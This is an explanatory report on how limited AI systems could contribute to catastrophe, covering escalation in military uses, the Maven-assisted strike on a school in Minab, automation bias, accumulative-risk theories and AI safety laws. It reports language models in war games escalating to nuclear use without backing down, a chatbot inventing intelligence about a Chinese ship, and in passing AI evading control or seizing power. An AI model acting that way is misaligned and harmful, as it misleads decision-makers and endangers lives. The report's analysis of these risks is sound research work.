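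Suppose two navies' unmanned boats meet, one fires a single shot by mistake, and each side's software answers every volley with 1.5 times as many shots. If each reply takes five seconds, volleys reach about 130 shots after a minute. If each reply had only 0.8 times as many shots, the exchange would die out. Neither navy could predict which would happen, because the result depends on both sides' software and each side keeps its own secret.

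The comparison with markets holds for speed and for the way rivals' programs interact. Competition also pushes armed forces, like trading firms, to react faster than their opponents. But no outside authority can halt a war the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone, or undo the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel trades. A state could order its own forces to stop, but that would leave them exposed if the enemy kept firing.

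In other ways, the comparison with markets overstates how easily a flash war could start. Ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to reach a target, they run out of ammunition, and most weapons still need a person's approval to fire. Cyberattacks and dense groups of drones come closer to the speed of trading. No flash war is known to have happened.

The closest equivalent to a circuit breaker would be a limit built into each side's weapons, such as a maximum number of shots they can fire without a new order. A state could adopt such a limit alone but would risk losing a real battle. Hotlines between governments help only if the fighting is slow enough for leaders to use them.

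### War games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports an early experiment on whether language models escalate conflicts. Eight copies of the same model each led an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from sending messages to launching nuclear weapons. The researchers tested five models, all now long out of date, and scored how aggressive their choices were.

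All five models escalated to some extent. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 even in a scenario that began without conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare, and a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to behave as an assistant launched the most.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. The experts and models made similar choices overall, but the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference to its choices, so the models were not really simulating particular people.

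In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a smaller, "tactical" nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw.

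The 95% figure is a result from Payne's games, not a forecast. The games began in severe crises, offered a ladder of nuclear options, and put no real population at risk. Small design changes also had large effects. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it knew the game would end on a fixed turn. A model may also treat the exercise as fiction, or repeat patterns from the many books and articles about how crises escalate.

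This objection also applies partly to Lamparth and colleagues' experts, because people in war games do not face real consequences either. The experiments are more useful as warnings about the advice models might give. A model that seldom suggests backing down could influence a tired official even if it controls nothing, but none of the three experiments measured whether a model's advice changes a person's decisions.

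### Targeting in the war on Iran

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how officers can use it to list and rank targets, choose a unit to attack them, and draw up new lists from damage reports within minutes. The system includes a language model, a role Anthropic's Claude filled from late 2024. The government later barred Anthropic from military work in a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

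O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That is about one every 86 seconds. According to Klare, the White House counted over 13,000 US targets in the first 38 days, or around 340 a day.

These rates don't show how long anyone spent checking each target, because officers had selected many of the fixed targets long before the war and several teams can work at once. A faster campaign also doesn't necessarily achieve more. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. By July the US commander had reportedly said that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November.

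Maven can also misidentify objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Later versions may do better. These figures measure how well it recognises objects in images, and an error of that kind probably did not cause the war's best-known mistake.

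### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Iranian state media counted 182 dead.

The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. US databases still listed it as a military site. Published accounts largely agree on these facts but differ on why nobody caught the mistake.

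In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the bombing described the site as the kind of fixed target that analysts choose in advance, from a list built up over decades. People should have noticed the new walls or found the school online, and Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to miss them. Klare notes that officials had also told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause.

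Cohen's sources put more of the blame on commanders. The sources said that the databases contained warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, and that senior officers bypassed those warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets.

A Bloomberg investigation in September attributed a larger role in the strike to software than earlier accounts had. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. They said Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, and some staff expected the system to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

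Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. After the strike, it added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence on a target, and the feature has reportedly caught some. Its addition suggests that an automatic check was possible, but not that the earlier software malfunctioned.

The accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. An old record that nobody checked could have sent missiles to the school without any AI. Maven may have made a check less likely by shortening the work from hours to minutes and giving staff unjustified confidence in the list. Whether it did is unresolved, because most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. A UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was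 a war crime, but that finding concerns US responsibility and does not settle what part the software played.

Staff cuts may have mattered as much as software. Torpey reports that the US command for the region had reduced its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that no such team reviewed the site. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, which is a little over a working week for ten people and about three months for one.

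The death toll at Minab exceeds SB 53's threshold. If one in 1,000 of the 13,000 targets had been an equally deadly mistake, about 2,000 people would have died, which would be terrible but far below the scale of a global catastrophe.

A smaller incident more closely resembled the way a military error could kill millions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that US forces prepared to board a Chinese vessel in the Middle East. An analyst had used a chatbot, which invented the claim that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials found the mistake shortly before the operation. Boarding the ship would probably not have started a war, but it would have caused a confrontation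 between the forces of two nuclear powers over a false claim.

### Promises to keep people in control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in Lima in November 2024. Russia, which has more warheads than any other country, joined neither statement.

The United States and China discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, so it is unclear whether "involved" means choosing a target, approving a list of 1,000 targets, or being able to call off an attack.

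The 2024 statement is clearer but narrow. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information used to make it. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980, when screens showed missiles that did not exist, would not have violated the statement, because people kept control of the weapons throughout.

In Minab, too, a human may have approved the strike. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This is his opinion rather than a finding, but Bloomberg also describes Maven as informing a human decision.

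### Why people defer to machines

Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output too much "automation bias". In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, and some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, about two-thirds followed it, although the instruments showed that the advice was wrong.

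In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those who knew least slightly distrusted it, and those with more experience made more balanced judgements. The result supports training military officers, but it can't show how much training they need because the participants were members of the public.

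People can also make the mistake of disregarding correct information from a machine. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Telling the crew to distrust machines would not have helped them.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. This is hard to learn on the job if the machine is usually right. If one target in 1,000 is wrong and an officer reviews 50 a day, the officer will see a wrong one about once every 20 working days and may never find out it was wrong. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

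Armed forces could measure how many errors reviewers catch by slipping records they know to be wrong into practice target lists. Airports already test their staff this way by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

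## Whether limited harms could add up to civilisational collapse

A nuclear war set off by a false warning could devastate much of the world within hours. The other harms described so far were much smaller, and the societies that suffered them mostly recovered. Share prices rebounded, power came back and companies rebuilt their computer systems. Harms like these could end civilisation only if they built up faster than people could repair them and the collapse that followed was permanent.

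### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent AI that seizes control of the world's resources to pursue some goal. An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

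The accumulative hypothesis has four premises:

1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, none of which threatens humanity by itself.
2. The disruptions spread through connected parts of society, for example from markets to politics.
3. They make one another worse.
4. They erode resilience, which is society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, so each new disruption is harder to correct than the last.

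Kasirzadeh also expects society to absorb most shocks until it crosses a critical threshold, after which even a small shock can cause sudden and widespread failure, much as a glass under rising pressure holds until it shatters. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, but does not estimate where any threshold lies or how close to one the world might be. The comparison with a glass also has an important limitation, because people can reinforce a society while it is under strain.

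### The scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals control huge networks of hijacked household devices.

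An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The weakest part of the scenario is its trigger, simultaneous blackouts on three continents. Kasirzadeh hypothesises that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, but these blackouts would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much the earlier erosion contributes. It also ends with the potential for irreversible collapse, without explaining why the survivors could not rebuild.

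Part of the scenario also requires AI more capable than the systems considered here. In it, the lost jobs are never replaced because AI maintains and improves itself and also does creative work. Surveillance, propaganda and attacks on power grids require much less capable AI.

### Polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more harm together than they would separately. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) distinguishes slow stresses, such as growing inequality, from the triggers that turn them into crises. Adam Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) applies the idea to AI and examines three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will do much more damage together than separately, and that the combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

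Bales argues only that each claim is plausible enough to deserve study, and compares this to the way NASA examines how a space mission could fail without predicting that it will.

The most useful part of the paper explains how one harm could leave society less able to deal with the others:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff, as Covid did in Britain's health service.
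- Rich people could buy protection from the harm, so those with the most power would have the least reason to act.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong.

Bales deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help, such as improving cyber defence, and mentions only in a footnote that one harm can reduce another. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation of AI, which could reduce its other harms. This is a reasonable way to study a worst case, but it can't show whether the interactions would do more harm than good.

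### The argument in five steps

Discussions of AI catastrophe seldom explain how the world would get from present systems to disaster, as Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains. Kasirzadeh's and Bales's arguments can be combined into one with five steps:

1. AI systems cause many separate harms.
2. The harms make one another worse, mainly by weakening society's ability to respond.
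3. As a result, damage builds up faster than people repair it.
4. Society eventually becomes so fragile that a shock it would once have absorbed causes a general collapse.
5. The collapse is permanent.

Plenty of evidence shows that limited AI systems cause many kinds of harm. The argument that these harms could add up to civilisational collapse also depends on whether they interact, whether they occur faster than people can repair them, and whether the resulting damage would last.

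### Do the harms interact?

Some limited harms cause further harm elsewhere. The NotPetya worm did much of its damage to companies it never infected, and a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's cars blocking streets. AI tools that find software flaws have led organisations to rush out updates, which can cause outages.

Each of these examples links only two or three systems. The argument holds only if harms in many areas weaken society's general ability to respond, and the evidence for that is uneven. Covid showed that a long emergency can use up a health service's spare capacity. But Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far, and that new kinds of work may replace the jobs that AI eliminates.

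Dependence on AI could also reduce resilience without any visible failure. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, quotes a specialist in food and water security warning that farmers who rely too heavily on any one technology become less resilient. A farmer with several crops and methods can rely on the others when one fails. The concern is sensible, but it is one expert's judgement rather than a measurement of how much AI has reduced resilience.

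If crises increasingly trigger each other, more of them should happen at the same time. *Dynamics of the polycrisis* (Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues, 2025) counted climatic, geophysical, ecological, economic, technological and conflict-related shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. After 2000, the number of shocks that struck the same country in the same year levelled off or fell in every region.

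This is mildly reassuring, but the study counted shocks without measuring their size, and it ended before Covid and the recent spread of AI. It also left out slow changes such as the loss of resilience. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025), an article about the same research, warns that colliding shocks can amplify one another. Two shocks in the same year may be a coincidence, so the counts can't show how often shocks amplify one another.

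### Do they outpace repair?

A simple example illustrates what the answer depends on. It is not a forecast, and nobody has measured its quantities in a real society.

Suppose a society suffers a shock each year that does 2 units of damage, where 100 units would mean nothing works. Each year it also repairs 20% of the damage from earlier years that remains. Damage grows at first, but so does the amount repaired. When damage reaches 10 units, the society repairs 2 units a year, which cancels out the next shock. In general, damage settles at s/r, where s is the yearly shock and r is the share repaired.

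Damage could also weaken repair, for example if engineers leave or the government runs out of money. In the table, all three societies start by repairing 20% of the damage. That share stays constant in one society, falls by 0.4 percentage points for every unit of damage in another, and falls by 1 percentage point per unit in the third.

| Year | Damage if repair stays at 20% | Damage if repair weakens slightly (0.4 points per unit) | Damage if repair weakens a lot (1 point per unit) |
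|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 12.5 | 28.6 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 13.6 | 68.6 |

If repair weakens slightly, damage still levels off, at about 14 units, but if it weakens a lot, damage keeps growing. The society can no longer repair anything after 16 years, and nothing works by year 56. The yearly shocks are the same size in all three cases, and the three societies look almost identical after five years.

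The society whose repair weakens slightly also has a critical threshold, at about 36 units of damage. If one exceptional shock pushes it past that point, it can no longer repair the 2 units that ordinary shocks add each year, and damage grows until the society collapses. A society whose repair stays at 20% has no such threshold and would return to 10 units after any single shock that left it functioning. Economists have found a similar threshold in a model of repeated natural disasters, in which losses stay moderate until disasters become too frequent or severe for the economy to pay for rebuilding.

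Data on extreme weather in rich countries give some support to both sides. According to *The Macroeconomic Implications of Extreme Weather Events* (2025), a column by economists on Naked Capitalism, minor disasters have no measurable effect on a region's output, which is evidence against the idea that small harms always add up. The most severe disasters reduce output by up to 2.2%, and output is still about 1.7% lower five years later.

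If the loss shrinks at a steady rate, those figures imply that a region recovers only about 5% of the remaining loss each year. A region that suffered such a disaster every ten years would end up roughly 3% to 5.5% below its normal path, which is a lasting loss but far from collapse.

Damage can also go unrepaired because nobody notices it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed sound until its reserves were too low to withstand a shock.

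Vredenburgh also points out that each decision to use AI may look safe on its own. If 1,000 decisions each independently add a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the total chance is almost 10%, but a regulator who judged them one at a time might approve them all. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a related point about everyday use of AI, correctly noting that "lower visibility does not establish lower significance", though low visibility is not evidence of high significance either.

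### The case for recovery

Societies have recovered from much worse than anything described in the earlier sections. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years, and the population regained its former size, though this took more than a century. Japan and West Germany lost millions of people and many of their cities in the Second World War, but both had passed their pre-war output by the mid-1950s.

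Longer records suggest that shocks can strengthen resilience. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), a study led by the archaeologist Philip Riris, compared prehistoric populations across 30,000 years. Those that had suffered frequent downturns were better able to withstand later ones and recover from them. The causes of the downturns included wars, volcanic eruptions and drying climates, according to Bournemouth University (2024). The accumulative hypothesis implies nearly the opposite, that each disruption leaves society weaker.

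The study measures population size, not whether institutions or technology survived. It also covers populations that depended much less on distant suppliers than modern cities do. Even so, its results make it hard to assume that repeated harm must erode resilience.

Failures also prompt reform. The crash of May 2010 led to new limits on share trading, and CrowdStrike began releasing its data files in stages after one of them disabled millions of computers. After the 2008 crisis, tests of how banks would cope with severe shocks became an important tool for central banks. In the repair example, if society learned to repair 30% of its damage each year instead of 20%, the damage would level off at under 7 units instead of 10. However, reform works best against sudden, obvious failures, and the accumulative hypothesis is mainly about slow ones.

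Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario and a similar one by other researchers for showing a society that moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People who lose jobs or rights to AI can vote, strike, sue or refuse to use it. Jedlička argues that the scenarios include only feedback that worsens the harm, not feedback that would slow it. This criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and expects citizens to resist surveillance. But Kasirzadeh expects this resistance to provoke even closer surveillance, which would weaken democracy further.

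Public resistance to AI makes a steady slide into disaster less likely, but it could also lead to violent conflict. Jedlička thinks that fear of powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before any such AI exists.

Separate systems seldom fail at the same time, so those still working can help the others recover. After the 2003 blackout, the affected states could rely on fuel, engineers and banks elsewhere. When several large organisations suffered failures within a week in November 2026, officials found no sign of a common cause. The main exceptions occur when systems share components or are attacked deliberately. Turchin and Denkenberger's scenario of many computer viruses spreading at once would be dangerous mainly because it could leave no unaffected region to send help.

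In reply to the historical argument, Kasirzadeh argues that past collapses were regional, while the modern world is so connected that trouble in one place can quickly spread everywhere. When the Western Roman Empire fell, China was largely unaffected. Kasirzadeh's example of a modern global shock is Covid, which disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. But world output recovered, passing its 2019 level in 2021, even though the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, enough for a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's measure. The close connections that spread the disease also helped scientists develop vaccines within a year.

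### Would the result be permanent?

Recovery from past disasters doesn't guarantee recovery from a larger one, but anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why society would not recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out what such an explanation requires in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They distinguish three outcomes that people often treat as one, and argue that evidence of severe harm is not evidence of permanent harm. Even a society that had not recovered after 50 years might still recover later.

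The table gives their definitions in short form, with the most plausible route for AI systems less capable than people.

| Outcome | What it means | Most plausible route for limited systems |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is left alive | Helping to start a nuclear war, or helping people design a disease |
| Irreversible collapse | People survive but can never restore a working civilisation | Long failures of power, communications and supplies in most regions at once |
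| Permanent disempowerment | People survive, perhaps comfortably, but permanently lose any real influence over their future | Surveillance and automated control in the hands of a few rulers |

Sienicki and Sienicki express the total risk as a sum:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given a catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe this century, and that 1% of such catastrophes would be permanent. The first part of the sum, the chance of a permanent catastrophe, is then 0.1%. The evidence from worms, crashes and blackouts bears mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, and very little on whether it would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate either probability.

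Extinction is the hardest outcome for limited systems to cause. People live on every continent, and many depend little on computers or power grids, so no series of market crashes and blackouts would kill them all. Even a nuclear war might leave survivors. Accumulated damage could still raise the risk indirectly. Bales notes that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war.

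Civilisational collapse is easier to imagine, because cities need constant deliveries of food, fuel and spare parts. If power and communications failed in most regions for months, governments might be unable to organise repairs even where they still had engineers and equipment. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this kind of feedback, where failed communications delay the repairs needed to restore them.

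It is much harder to explain why such a collapse would be permanent. Survivors would have books, tools and scrap metal, and some would remember how things worked. Most of the easily reached coal and oil would be gone, which could slow rebuilding. But survivors would have centuries to recover, and different regions could try separately. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Sienicki and Sienicki identify a mechanism that would prevent every region from doing so. Limited AI systems could perhaps contribute to a collapse, but there is no good evidence that they could make it irreversible.

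Permanent disempowerment is the most plausible of the three for limited systems, because it doesn't require a catastrophe. Recognising faces, sorting messages and tracking phones are narrow tasks, and human rulers can supply the goals. A government that could identify every opponent early might be much harder to overthrow than past dictatorships, which needed huge numbers of informers and loyal police. Bales treats extreme concentration of power as one path to existential catastrophe.

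Such a regime would still have to last indefinitely and face no serious rivals. Past dictatorships have ended through wars, economic failure and quarrels among the rulers, and surveillance helps prevent only some of these. A regime confined to one country would also leave most of humanity free. AI surveillance could plausibly make tyranny last longer, but a permanent worldwide tyranny would require much more.

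Bales's other paths depend on more capable AI. In one, people hand over most important decisions because AI makes them better, faster or more cheaply, and competition prevents anyone from taking them back. In the other, AI systems seize power themselves. People would have less reason to give up control to systems that do most jobs worse than they do, and could replace those systems more easily. The danger is greater if people have lost their own skills. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an organisation may keep the legal right to switch a system off but be unable to do so because nobody remembers how to do the work by hand. Relearning the work would be difficult but possible.

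## What AI safety rules and company frameworks cover

Most rules written to prevent an AI catastrophe apply to a few companies that train very large general-purpose models. Computer worms, trading programs and grid controllers mostly come under older laws on computer crime, financial markets and electricity, if any law covers them.

Rules can cover AI systems based on their capabilities, the amount of computation used to train them, or how people use them. Only rules based on use reliably cover a weak system assigned to a dangerous task.

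### Company frameworks

Several large AI companies have published safety frameworks, which state in advance what abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. The companies test their new models for such abilities. In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulated task with and without the model, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helps.

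Testing a model's abilities measures danger more directly than counting computation does. But each company's framework covers only its own models, and the company chooses which abilities to test. The tests also show little about where customers will install a model. A model far too weak to help build a weapon would pass, and a water company could still use it to control its pumps.

### California, New York and Illinois

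California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the operations used in any later fine-tuning. All developers of these models must publish basic information about them and report serious incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The public will have no right to see the reports. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later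 ones.

Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. They share the thresholds for casualties and damage given earlier for SB 53, but harm on that scale counts only if it happens in a single incident and a frontier model contributes to it in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.
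- It evades the control of its developer or user.

On a plain reading, this leaves out the case Halstead and Righetti modelled, in which AI helps a person write a worm and the person releases it. It also leaves out harm that builds up over many small incidents, as described in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, takes effect in 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Illinois requires outside evaluation of models, while California and New York leave it optional. None of the three laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down completely. An earlier California bill would have required this, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

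New York is still setting up enforcement of the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general created a unit to enforce the law in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

The United States has no equivalent federal law. CSIS reports that an executive order from June 2026 lets companies voluntarily give the government early access to their models. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives in July, defines catastrophic risk much as the states do. Like SB 53, it excludes lawful federal government activity, which would include most military use.

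*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, defends the states' emphasis on disclosure by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is fair for frontier models but weaker for a pump controller, which may stay in place for 20 years.

### The EU AI Act's two tracks

The European Union regulates both large models and dangerous uses. Its rules for large models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

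An explanatory passage in the Act, which Uuk and colleagues quote, lists several dangers discussed in earlier sections, including interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction that affects an entire city. But the Act ties systemic risk to "the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", so the same chain reaction would not count as a systemic risk if a narrow control program set it off.

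The second track covers high-risk uses, whatever the size of the model. For example, it covers AI systems that serve as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier of such a system must manage its risks, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. No American law on frontier AI has an equivalent track.

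The EU AI Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so the Act would not have covered the alarm software that failed in Ohio in 2003. The Act also exempts military systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not share trading.

The high-risk rules are also late. They were due to start in August 2026, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The date moved partly because the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

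Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU's amendment delayed these requirements but barely changed them. The delay also creates a problem for infrastructure, because the Act largely exempts systems already in use when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A controller installed in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for decades.

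| Instrument | What brings a system under it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Dangerous abilities in the company's own models | Now, on the company's terms |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same two numbers | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
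| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | A listed use, such as a safety component in the power supply | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | A safety component of a product such as a lift | From 2 August 2028 |

### Why lawmakers count operations

A company can calculate a model's training computation before training begins, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second take about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. The company can test for dangerous abilities only after the model is at least partly trained, and the results are open to dispute.

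A compute threshold also exempts small developers. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, far more than a university laboratory could afford. At the same rate, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the US government adopt the lower threshold, 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that this threshold could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. He compared it with leading models, which he associates with about 10^27 operations (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

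Anthropic's proposal would apply only to developers that meet a computation test and also either have more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with one $14 million training run would be exempt, so the objection would be a good one only if computation were the sole test.

### What a computation threshold misses

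Some leading models fall below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than this, and that some of those models had advanced the frontier.

The statement covers only most models, and one reader points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded the threshold. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold remains subject to SB 53, but it doesn't have to publish the reports the law requires for its smaller models.

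Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said the rules had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, because they relied on the 10^26 figure. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reports that McCandlish thinks a lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

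Better training methods will push more models below any fixed computation threshold. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 10^25 in 2028 and 10^24 in 2030. It would fall outside SB 53 almost at once and outside the EU's presumption about two years later, but would be just as dangerous. Anthropic's proposal acknowledges that such a decline could make a threshold based on abilities more sensible.

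Small open-weight models are far below the American threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. Alibaba has said that it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used as many for Qwen3.6-27B, the smaller Qwen model in Palisade's experiment, the total would be about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is about a seventeenth of the American threshold and also below the European one.

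This also weakens proposals for international control. backslashN argues that many of them rely on monitoring the large computing clusters where companies train advanced models. If training a dangerous model no longer requires such a cluster, inspectors could miss it.

No threshold based on training computation, however low, can cover fixed programs, because they involve no training. Examples include NotPetya, the selling program of May 2010 and the software on Knight Capital's faulty server. Training computation also does not measure a system's speed, number of copies, uniformity or authority.

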